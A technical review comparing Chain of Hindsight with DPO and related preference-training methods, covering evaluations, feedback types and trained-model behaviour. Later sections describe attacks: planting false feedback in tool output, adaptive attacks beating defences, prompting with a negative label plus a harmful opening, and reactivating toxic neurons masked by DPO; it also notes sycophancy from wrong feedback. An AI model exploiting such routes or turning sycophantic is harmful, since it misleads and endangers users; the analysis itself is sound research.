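Conditioning has the same target as SFT on the chosen answers, but it may get closer to that target with limited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare return conditioning with imitating only the best episodes. Their guarantees for the two methods are nearly the same, except that conditioning learns from every episode. A rejected summary can still teach a model how summaries are written and which parts of a post matter. But the network also has to learn two kinds of behaviour and keep them apart. The possible gain is modest for preference pairs, because dropping the rejected answers removes only half the texts.

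CoH's chains also give the model an earlier answer to improve on. After a text of the form "Bad: $z$ Good:", the ideal model gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(y \succ z)$. In the toy case, the result depends on which answer carries the bad label:

| Earlier answer, labelled bad | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 1.04 |
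| B | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.14 |
| A | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.24 |

The better the earlier answer, the better the next one has to be. A user could use this by letting the model write an answer after "Good:", putting that answer back into the prompt with a bad label, and asking again. For the ideal model, the second attempt raises the expected reward only from 1.11 to 1.15. The gain is small because the two answers in each training pair were written independently, so the earlier answer sets a minimum quality for the next one but provides no material for it. Training on pairs in which the better answer is a revision of the worse one could teach the model to edit.

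Liu and colleagues asked a model trained with CoH and one trained with RLHF for a summary, then twice for an improved version, with each model's previous summary in the prompt. The CoH model's second and third summaries were better than its first, but the RLHF model's were not.

In ordinary use, the prompt contains no earlier attempt, so the ideal CoH model averages over all the answers that might have been the rejected one. In the toy case, that average is 0.29, 0.52 and 0.19, the same as for conditional SFT. Liu and colleagues' labellers judged CoH better than conditional SFT in this setting. Since the two methods have the same ideal result, any real advantage must come from how a real network learns from limited data.

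## How strong is the evidence for Chain of Hindsight?

The main evidence for CoH is a human evaluation by its inventors, in which raters preferred its summaries and dialogue to those of SFT, conditional SFT and PPO. In later comparisons, other researchers trained CoH and DPO on the same data and got less favourable results for CoH. On Anthropic's dialogues, CoH scored below both DPO and SFT. On a smaller set of revised answers, it did better than DPO on open-ended requests but worse on truthfulness. No independent group seems to have repeated the original evaluation.

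### The original human evaluation

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and models from Meta's OPT family. They combined three sets of human comparisons: 19,578 pairs of answers to questions from OpenAI's WebGPT project, Anthropic's dialogues, and OpenAI's pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They then hired 75 raters to compare each CoH output with one from a rival method and pick the better one or declare a tie. The raters judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table averages over these criteria, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

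| Rival method | Summaries: CoH wins | Summaries: rival wins | Dialogue: CoH wins | Dialogue: rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 57.5% | 19.9% | 49.5% | 15.2% |
| SFT | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7% | 21.4% | 56.0% | 13.9% |
| RLHF (PPO) | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Excluding ties, CoH beat RLHF in about 60% of comparisons on both tasks. This is unlikely to be due to chance. With this share of ties, CoH's lead on summaries would be two standard errors above zero after about 140 independent judgements, or roughly two per rater.

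CoH led SFT by 15.8 points on summaries and 20.3 on dialogue. Its leads over conditional SFT were smaller, at 12.7 and 14.7 points, but they reveal more about the method. Since the two methods have the same ideal result, the leads suggest that something about CoH's training texts helped in practice, either the chains or the more varied wording of the labels. (With plain labels only, CoH still beat RLHF on summaries, by 42.4% to 32.1%.)

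CoH's lead over RLHF varied widely across the criteria behind the averages. In summarization, CoH won by 49.2% to 28.9% on coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary contains), but only by 38.7% to 31.8% on accuracy. A longer summary can cover more, so length may explain part of the lead on coverage. In dialogue, CoH led by 19.4 points on harmlessness and 7.6 on helpfulness.

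The raters also read edited dialogues instead of chatting with the models. Liu and colleagues took recorded dialogues, replaced each of the assistant's turns with output from the model they were testing, and kept the human turns. From the second turn on, the human messages were replies to text that had been removed. This saved money and treated all the methods alike, but it is quite different from ordinary use.

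### How good was the PPO baseline?

Liu and colleagues built the PPO baseline themselves and tuned it for the best results they could get. The table gives a rough idea of how strong that baseline was. Excluding ties, CoH's odds of winning on summaries were 1.47 to 1 against RLHF and 1.56 to 1 against SFT. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for these methods, RLHF would beat SFT only 51% of the time. The same calculation gives 57% for dialogue and puts RLHF about level with conditional SFT on both tasks.

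On summaries, reinforcement learning seems to have added almost nothing to SFT. This can easily happen with PPO, as Xu, Fu and colleagues found when they ran it with basic settings. In the evaluation, CoH beat a PPO model that was little better than SFT, which is weak evidence that CoH would beat a well-tuned one.

The evaluation doesn't compare CoH with DPO. Liu and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2023, three months before DPO came out, but the version published in 2024 has no DPO baseline either. The closest baseline is SFT with unlikelihood. It lost to CoH about as often as the pretrained model did on summaries, and slightly more often in dialogue, so the unlikelihood term seems to have cancelled the benefit of SFT. Unlikelihood training lacks the weight DPO gives each example, so this result is weak evidence about how DPO would have done.

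The results against PPO are not a reliable way to compare DPO with CoH, because the two PPO models came from different training runs by different groups. In the DPO paper's experiment, which also used GPT-J and Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, close to CoH's 60%. But if one PPO model was much weaker than the other, DPO and CoH would differ greatly despite the similar percentages.

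### The automatic tests and the size trend

Liu and colleagues also scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. CoH scored highest on every version of ROUGE. RLHF came second, slightly ahead of conditional SFT.

The automatic dialogue test is harder to interpret because the models only had to classify which of two recorded dialogues people had preferred, not write any themselves. CoH was again the most accurate and RLHF second, while adding the unlikelihood term made SFT less accurate. A model can be good at this and still write poor answers, as the DPO model did in Razin and colleagues' graph experiment. The evidence about what the CoH model writes in dialogue therefore comes from the human raters.

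For summarization, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of different sizes. CoH was slightly worse than SFT in small models, but overtook both SFT and RLHF as size increased. One plausible reason is that small models can't distinguish the two labels well enough to benefit from the bad answers.

The later comparisons with DPO used models with 7 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-J has. If size were all that mattered, CoH should have beaten SFT in those comparisons too.

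### CoH and DPO on Anthropic's dialogues

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B with several methods on the four parts of Anthropic's dataset, one about harmlessness and three about helpfulness. Their method, PRO, works with rankings of any length and trains the model to make the best answer more probable than all the others, then the second best more probable than those below it, and so on.

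To test longer rankings, they also made two enlarged datasets by adding a third answer to every pair, written by Alpaca-7B in one dataset and ChatGPT in the other. One reward model ranked the three answers for training, and a different one scored the trained models' output. The scores below run from 0 to 100. LLaMA-7B scored 38.9 before training. On the enlarged datasets, SFT used only the highest-ranked answer to each prompt.

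| Training data | SFT | RLHF | CoH | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.8 | 48.9 | 45.0 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Pairs plus an Alpaca answer | 57.7 | 57.3 | 47.2 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Pairs plus a ChatGPT answer | 63.8 | 58.7 | 55.6 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

CoH scored below DPO, SFT and RLHF on all three datasets, and on each of the four parts within them. On the original pairs, RLHF was hardly better than SFT, so the PPO baseline that outperformed CoH here looks about as weak as the one CoH outperformed in the original study.

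The two studies' results differ most on harmlessness. Liu and colleagues' raters judged CoH more harmless than SFT in 44.0% of comparisons and SFT more harmless in 18.6%, the largest lead CoH had over SFT on any criterion. In Song and colleagues' experiment with the original pairs, CoH scored 45.5 on the harmlessness part, compared with 56.0 for SFT and 51.2 for LLaMA-7B before any training.

A possible explanation is that the labels had too little effect, so the model wrote harmful answers even after the positive label. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, says more generally that prompt-based methods such as CoH are not enough to make a model recognize what people prefer. But CoH's good results with human raters suggest that the labels can work, so the outcome may depend on implementation details.

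CoH did best on the other automatic measure, BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. After training on the original pairs, CoH scored 24.1, DPO 22.6 and SFT 21.8. A method that imitates the chosen answers should do well on BLEU, though SFT imitates them too and scored lower. CoH's lead came entirely from the helpfulness parts. It trailed on both measures for harmlessness, where its BLEU score was 13.3, behind SFT at 15.1 and DPO at 16.3.

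The reward score is the more relevant of the two, because a good reply can share few words with the reference. But it only approximates human judgement, and automatic judges can find clear differences where people see almost none. When Song and colleagues compared PRO's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, GPT-4 favoured PRO by 55% to 41%, while three human annotators split 22.5% to 21.3% on the same samples, with the rest tied. The 7.8-point gap between DPO and CoH could likewise look smaller to people. However, the gap recurs in every part of every dataset, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

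CoH also gained less from the better answers in the enlarged datasets. Adding an Alpaca answer raised SFT by 8.8 points, DPO by 6.5 and CoH by 2.2. SFT could copy the best of the three answers. If the CoH texts presented the answers in pairs, the middle one would have been labelled good whenever it appeared beside the worst, which would make the positive label a weaker signal of quality. With ChatGPT's answers, CoH gained 10.6 points over the original pairs, but SFT gained 15.0.

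### CoH and DPO on revised answers

In *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on a different kind of data. They started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that already follows instructions, and selected prompts that it answered badly. They then had ChatGPT revise each bad answer with as few changes as possible, drawing on a better answer from an existing dataset. This gave 17,333 pairs of original and revised answers. Their own method, FIGA, raises the probability of the words that the revision added and lowers the probability of those it removed.

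| Test | Alpaca-7B | SFT | CoH | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 3.96 | 4.56 | 4.24 | 4.23 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.6 | 40.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 33.7 | 22.0 | 28.2 | 34.8 |
| WinoGender (gender bias) | 55.6 | 55.3 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias, lower is better) | 61.1 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 61.2 |
| Vicuna (open-ended requests) | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
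| WizardLM (open-ended requests) | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 7.7 |

ChatGPT rated the open-ended answers from 1 to 10. Guo and colleagues print an overall average of 32.7 for both CoH and DPO, but the CoH figure looks like a mistake. Their formula gives CoH an average of 31.3, slightly below Alpaca-7B's 31.7 before training. They probably swapped the averages for CoH and RRHF, another baseline, which is printed as 31.3 and should be 32.7.

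DPO's real lead of 1.4 points doesn't mean much either, because the average combines scores out of 10 with scores out of 100. The two open-ended tests, where CoH did better, are scored out of 10, so they barely affect the average. Multiplying their scores by 10 would cut DPO's lead to about 0.5 points.

The individual tests are more informative. CoH and SFT improved on open-ended requests and got worse on TruthfulQA, and SFT changed more on both. DPO stayed closer to Alpaca-7B on both. These results are roughly what we would expect if CoH mainly imitates the chosen answers. ChatGPT's revisions were much better than Alpaca's answers, so imitating them helped with open-ended requests. TruthfulQA is multiple choice and depends on which option the model gives the highest probability, so it doesn't measure whether the model's written answers became less truthful.

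A small human evaluation gave a similar result. Three people compared FIGA's answers with each of the other methods' answers to 30 of the Vicuna prompts. FIGA won 57% of the time against CoH and against SFT, and 73% against DPO and against the original Alpaca-7B. CoH therefore did better than DPO against FIGA, but the difference is only five of the 30 prompts and could well be due to chance.

Guo and colleagues also used neither of CoH's safeguards. They hid none of the earlier tokens, because their dataset was smaller than the original one. This makes copying especially easy here, since each chosen answer is a light revision of the rejected one. They also left out the pretraining text, to make the comparison with PPO fairer. They ran DPO with the settings its inventors recommend.

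It's hard to say how much the missing safeguards hurt CoH. Its MMLU score didn't fall, so there is no sign that the model forgot general knowledge without the pretraining text. SFT's TruthfulQA score fell even more than CoH's, which suggests that the training answers contributed more to that drop than the missing safeguards did. The description of the CoH baseline, in which each answer gets a prefix such as "A helpful answer:", would also fit conditional SFT. If each training text contained only one answer, chains of answers had no effect on the result.

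The data may have been difficult for DPO as well, if the model's representations of the two answers in a pair were similar enough to cause likelihood displacement.

The PRO and FIGA papers each promote their own method and report that it did best overall, which is a reason to be careful with those two methods' leads over the others. The comparison between CoH and DPO is less affected, since neither research group had a stake in which of the two did better. But the groups also had little reason to tune either one, so the result could depend on which method's default settings happened to suit the data.

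### A close relative of CoH

In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) tested a method they call Hindsight, which is closer to conditional SFT than to CoH. Each training text contains an instruction, a written judgement of one answer, and then that answer. They compared it with a variant of DPO in which the model first uses the judgement to revise the answer. DPO then trains the model with the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

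The experiments used two versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, one pretrained and one already trained for chat. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a general request over an older OpenAI model's answer. The summaries were scored with ROUGE.

| Test and starting model | Before training | Hindsight | DPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pretrained | 1.9 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
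| AlpacaEval, chat | 81.1 | 36.7 | 83.2 |
| Summaries, pretrained | 10.9 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Summaries, chat | 23.4 | 37.5 | 28.2 |

The chat model's collapse on AlpacaEval after Hindsight training is weak evidence against CoH. Xu, Cai and colleagues argue that training on unsatisfactory answers inevitably raises the risk of producing them, but the 1,317 examples behind the AlpacaEval results included no satisfactory answers. The model was trained to write flawed answers after criticism, then tested on writing good ones. CoH's training data, by contrast, include a chosen answer for every rejected one.

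The training data for summaries did include satisfactory answers, and on this task Hindsight beat the DPO variant from both starting points. The comparison isn't entirely fair to DPO, because the DPO variant learned from revisions that the model had written itself. A pretrained model is bad at revising, which probably explains why the DPO variant gained almost nothing when it started from one. ROUGE also favours methods that imitate answers of the right form.

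These experiments show most clearly that the effect of imitating answers depends on the starting model. The pretrained model learned something even from flawed answers because it could hardly answer requests. The chat model already wrote much better answers than the ones in the data, and imitating them made it worse. CoH would face the same problem if its chosen answers were worse than what the model could already write. In Olmo 3, SFT on such answers did harm while DPO still helped, but nobody seems to have run CoH in that setting.

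### Missing replications

To replicate the original study, a group would have to train a model with CoH's chains and both safeguards, then have people compare its outputs with those of an SFT model and a well-tuned PPO model. No independent group appears to have published such a replication, including in 2025 and 2026. Luo and colleagues' 2025 work on verbal feedback revived the broader idea of conditioning a model on judgements, but their method doesn't use CoH's chains of ranked answers.

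Song and colleagues' experiment comes closest to repeating the original, because it used one of the same datasets and a model of similar size. Its results contradict the original ranking of CoH, SFT and RLHF, but a reward model judged the outputs instead of people. Having people compare the same trained models could show whether the disagreement comes from the judges or from the training. This would be fairly cheap by current standards, since the models have only 7 billion parameters and both datasets are public.

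## What kinds of feedback can each method learn from?

Suppose a labeller reads an answer and comments that it is "correct but too long". How much of the comment reaches the model depends on the form of the training data:

| Training data | What remains of "correct but too long" |
|---|---|
| Preference pair | The answer won or lost against another one |
| Pair with ties allowed | The answer won, lost or tied |
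| Rating | A number, such as 7 out of 10 |
| Single label | Good or bad |
| Written critique | Both judgements |

DPO in its original form learns only from preference pairs, so it can use at most one bit of information from a written comment, namely which of two responses is better. CoH can in principle use the whole comment, because its training texts can contain any words. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) arranges training methods on a similar scale, from full critiques to preference pairs.

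DPO can reinforce the wrong quality because a preference pair doesn't record why one answer was preferred. If a long, correct answer is preferred to a short, wrong one, the model can lower its loss by giving more accurate answers or just longer ones.

### Ties, ratings and single labels in DPO

If the rival answer is short but has a small mistake, the labeller may see no clear winner. Standard DPO has no way to represent a tie, and Meta discarded pairs of similar quality when it trained Llama 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley-Terry model with older models that give ties a probability of their own. In one of them, the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the difference seems smaller than a threshold $\alpha$. If $d$ is the implicit reward of one answer minus that of the other, then

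$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d - \alpha) - \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$, so that equally good answers tie half the time. When the two answers' implicit rewards differ by $d = 3$, the chance of a tie falls to 11%. The loss for a tied pair, $-\log P(\text{tie})$, is lowest at $d = 0$, so training on ties brings the two implicit rewards closer together.

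To test this, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs made standard DPO worse, since it had to treat the slightly better translation as a winner. The versions that allow ties translated about as well as standard DPO did with clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. The ties therefore acted mainly as a restraint. (Entering each tied pair twice in standard DPO, once in each order, would also put the lowest loss at $d = 0$, but the main experiments don't include this simpler remedy.)

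Ratings add the size of the difference. Viano and colleagues add the rating to the reward in the classic objective and repeat DPO's derivation. With $s$ for the rating, the loss of their method, RDPO, for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big] - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

A smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. Suppose $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ are both 0.1, as in the main experiments, and the ratings differ by 2. The expression inside $\sigma$ then starts at −2 instead of 0, which raises the pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.88. The gap between the log ratios has to reach 20 before the loss falls to 0.69, the starting loss for every pair in standard DPO. Pairs with a larger rating difference therefore move the policy further.

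Comparisons are an inefficient way to measure large differences in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with a reward 5 points lower wins only about one comparison in 150, so estimating the gap takes hundreds of labels. One accurate rating gives it directly. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove from DPO's error bound a term that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

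Inaccurate ratings do limited harm if $\beta_1$ is large enough. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO got worse quickly at a $\beta_1$ of 1/40 but hardly changed at 1/10. Another version of their method keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty when the gap in implicit reward differs from the gap in ratings. The penalty applies only to pairs with ratings, and this version still beat DPO when half the pairs had none.

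A rating doesn't preserve the reason for a judgement. Luo and colleagues point out that the judgements "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8.

People who use a chatbot seldom compare two answers, but they may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapt DPO to such single labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out the method in a form that gives these losses for a single answer:

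$$\text{good: } \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big)\big] \qquad \text{bad: } \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho_\theta(x,y))\big)\big]$$

The reference point $z_0$ replaces the rival answer and is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Training pushes the log ratios of good answers above $z_0$ and those of bad answers below it. *SLIME* (2026) notes that the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for a dataset with far more of one label than the other.

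KTO also differs from DPO in that it largely ignores the examples the policy gets most wrong. It weights each example in proportion to the slope of $\sigma$, which peaks at 0.25 at the reference point and falls to 0.007 when a good answer's log ratio is so low that the expression inside $\sigma$ is −5. DPO gives a pair that is equally far on the wrong side a weight of 0.99. Ignoring such examples helps if they are mislabeled but hurts if they are just difficult.

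Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example and trained models on these with KTO. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90% fewer good examples. In these tests, then, knowing which answers had been paired helped little. Conditional SFT, which can use the same single labels, did significantly worse than DPO on models with 13 billion or more parameters. CoH may have the same weakness when it trains on single-answer texts, since that is a form of conditional SFT.

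DPO can also use a written critique indirectly. If someone shortens the "correct but too long" answer without changing its content, the short version can be the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. The two differ only in length, so the pair preserves the criticism. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes existing work that turns written feedback into synthetic preference data while limiting changes to the model's behaviour in unrelated contexts. The drawback is that a person or a model has to understand the critique and write the revision.

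### Does the wording of CoH's labels matter?

CoH could use free-form comments, but Liu and colleagues used only fixed templates. "A good summary:" gives the model no more information about a particular summary than "Good:" does. Their experiment on wording therefore tests whether familiar phrases help the model use a label, but not whether giving reasons for the label helps.

Human raters compared summaries from two CoH models, one trained with the worded labels and one with plain labels. They preferred the worded version in 15.1% of comparisons and the plain one in 10.6%, and declared a tie in 74.3%. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text reports 14.1% and 11.6%, which would reduce the worded version's lead from 4.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

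With so many ties, a 4.5-point lead would need about 500 independent judgements to be two standard errors above zero, and a 2.5-point lead would need about 1,600. Liu and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they collected, so the benefit of wording is small at best and may be zero.

### Training on free critiques

Luo and colleagues trained a feedback-conditional policy on free-form critiques. Each training example starts with a critique of the answer, between two special markers, followed by the prompt and the answer itself. This is in effect conditional SFT with a sentence or two in place of a label, so the Bayes formula for feedback labels also gives its ideal result.

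CoH is intended to let a model combine parts of different critiques. A model that has seen some answers described as "correct but too long" and others as "wrong but concise" might produce one that is "correct and concise", even though few training answers fit that description. The CoH paper compares this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after seeing bananas and surfers separately.

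The experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, which wrote eight answers to each problem. Luo and colleagues dropped problems where all eight answers were right or all were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer to each of the others. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote the critiques. Its instructions allowed it to describe an answer only broadly, not to mention where it went wrong, so the critiques were much like "correct but too long".

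After this offline stage comes an online one:

1. The training program picks a positive critique from a pool and puts it before a new prompt.
2. The model writes four answers.
3. GPT-5-nano writes a fresh critique of each answer.
4. The model trains on each answer with its fresh critique in place of the one requested.

The last step corrects the model's mistakes. For example, if the model wrote a wrong answer after "accurate and clear", this step trains it to associate that answer with a negative critique instead.

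Luo and colleagues compared the offline stage with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (SFT on correct answers only). They compared the online stage with GRPO trained on the scores that GPT-5-nano gave alongside its critiques. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 38.7% |
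| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Offline, the critiques were slightly less useful than keeping only the correct answers. With the online stage, the method matched the best scalar method on each set of benchmarks. Its leads of 0.3 points are too small to count as a real difference.

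These results show that words can replace scores as a training signal, but not that the method works without a way to check answers. GPT-5-nano saw the correct final answer when it wrote its critiques, and its scores determined which critiques went into the positive pool. The experiments also don't test the surfing banana idea directly, because the requested critiques came from that pool and were not new combinations.

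The model learned what the critiques meant. It solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems when the prompt began with a fully positive critique and 17.1% when it began with a fully negative one, compared with 63.8% before training. With a critique close to "correct but too long", its average answer length grew from 605 to 722 tokens, and accuracy fell to 61.1%.

Length also caused the method's clearest failure. Although the method could represent the criticism "too long", it could not safely optimise for brevity. When the requested critiques in the online stage praised concise answers, the answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Leaving length out of those critiques fixed this.

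Training with critiques in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result", gave an average maths accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for a reviewer's critiques in otherwise identical runs. Both were well above the starting 27.0%. When the model was trained to write the critiques instead of conditioning on them, its accuracy fell to 9.1%.

### Learning from error messages

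Some later methods use written feedback during training but don't need it in the prompt afterwards. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the model writes a draft, receives a critique and writes a refined answer, then learns to produce the refined answer without the critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also trains the model to predict critiques, but only to supplement reinforcement learning.

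One of the strongest results comes from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has the model answer a question $x$ and then shows the same model the question with feedback $f$, such as an error message. The model doesn't write a second answer. It recomputes the probability of each token in the first one, and the change becomes the training signal:

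$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the signal is −1.79, and training makes that token less likely even when the model doesn't see the feedback. In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The signal was close to zero for most of the code and concentrated on the part that sets the end of the range. GRPO would have given every token the same signal. If the feedback were "correct but too long", SDPO could ideally discourage the padding and leave the correct steps alone.

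Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. They evaluated the model on the same problems they trained it on, with half of the tests held back, so the figures don't measure performance on new problems.

Besides error messages, the feedback could include a correct solution that the model had found in another attempt, and both contributed to the gain. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the error messages, 42.6% with only the solutions and 48.3% with both.

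SDPO depends on how well the model can interpret feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. CoH similarly did worse than SFT in small models.

### When the critique is wrong

Tayal and colleagues object that a model trained to condition on critiques may learn to follow all of them, including incorrect ones. They cite evidence that incorrect feedback leads to sycophancy even when it is well meant. Someone could also plant false feedback, for example in the output of a tool the model uses.

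Luo and colleagues reply that critiques don't have to be detailed or expert, only "non-deceptive". The method can still work when some critiques are wrong. Suppose a model is right half the time, and the critic describes 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones as correct. An ideal feedback-conditional policy would then be right 82% of the time when the prompt asks for a correct answer. Random errors weaken the effect without reversing it. But if the critic praises wrong answers more often than right ones, perhaps because the wrong ones sound confident, the policy becomes less accurate than the original model. Luo and colleagues tested vague critiques but not false ones, so their experiments don't show how much error the method tolerates.

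Checking the result against a separate reward offers more protection. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* gives refined answers their own reward, so if a bad critique makes an answer worse, the refined answer should score poorly. But the same judge supplies both the critique and the reward, so it may make the same mistake in both. Program tests are more independent. Hübotter and colleagues also tried mixing SDPO's signal with GRPO's, which depends only on the measured reward. The mixture did much better than SDPO alone on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which interpreted the feedback less reliably, but slightly worse on larger models.

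Tayal and colleagues list ways to defend against false feedback that arrives while the model is in use, such as training models to rank instructions by their source. Each defence covers only a narrow range of attacks, and in one study they cite, adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested. They suggest systems should verify where feedback came from before acting on it.

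## How do the trained models behave differently?

A DPO model gives its improved answers without a label in the prompt, while a CoH model writes the preferred or the rejected kind of answer depending on the label. Hardly anyone has tested both models for the behaviours below, so most of the comparison comes from separate experiments or from what the two losses imply.

### Control by label

The Bayes formula for the "Good:" label also works for "Bad:" if we replace an answer's chance of winning with its chance of losing. In the toy case from the earlier sections, an ideal CoH model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.11, 0.48 and 0.42 after "Bad:". Its expected reward is then 0.69, compared with 1.11 after "Good:". DPO has no label for requesting worse answers. People can still ask a DPO model for a poor answer in ordinary words, but DPO doesn't train it to comply.

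The 24 example templates that Liu and colleagues list include negative labels such as "a bad summary is:" and "you are a disrespectful and biased assistant:". For summaries, this does little harm, since the rejected answer is just a weaker summary. In Anthropic's dialogues, the rejected answer is sometimes the more harmful one, so CoH directly trains the model to write harmful replies when it sees a label of this kind. (Three of the 24 templates have the answers the wrong way round, with the preferred answer after the negative label. These look like misprints. If the training runs used them, the labels would have had a weaker effect.)

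Liu and colleagues don't report what their model writes after a negative label, so nobody knows how strong this effect is in CoH. The closest evidence comes from a method of the same type, Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy, which solved about four times as many maths problems after a positive critique as after a negative one.

Safety depends partly on who writes the label. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can insert the positive label automatically and filter out messages that contain known negative ones. But the user's message comes before that label, and it could end with a negative label and the opening words of a harmful answer. It is an open question which label the model would then follow. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who runs the model can choose the label.

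### Does DPO remove the rejected behaviour?

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO to see what had happened to its ability to write toxic text. The part of the model they studied has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. When one of these neurons activates, it adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representation of the text, which makes some tokens more likely and others less. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from this representation, then searched for neurons whose vectors pointed in the direction the classifier had learned. Many of those neurons made swear words and insults more likely.

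They then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, where the chosen continuation was ordinary and the rejected one was toxic. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

DPO had hardly changed the weights, and the toxic neurons still had practically the same vectors. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the internal representation, which made the toxic neurons activate less. To check this, Lee and colleagues multiplied by ten the weights that determine when a toxic neuron activates, for just seven neurons in the DPO model. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458 and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before, so DPO had not removed the model's ability to produce toxic text.

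Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation covers only a small part of the effect. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activation after DPO and left the rest unchanged. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them reduced toxicity and the others increased it, so the net reduction was the difference between two large opposing effects.

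Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" after DPO, and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. The first claim has good support, but they infer the second from the finding that DPO spreads small changes across the network. The clearest demonstration of a reversal is still Lee and colleagues' experiment on a model with 355 million parameters.

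*MetaSteer* (2026) suggests a simple explanation for why such a reversal might work. When each answer is a single token, DPO pushes the hidden vector in a fixed direction, so *MetaSteer* approximates DPO's effect as adding roughly the same shift for every prompt. If that holds for some behaviour, subtracting the shift would undo the training. But the approximation is local, and whole answers have many tokens.

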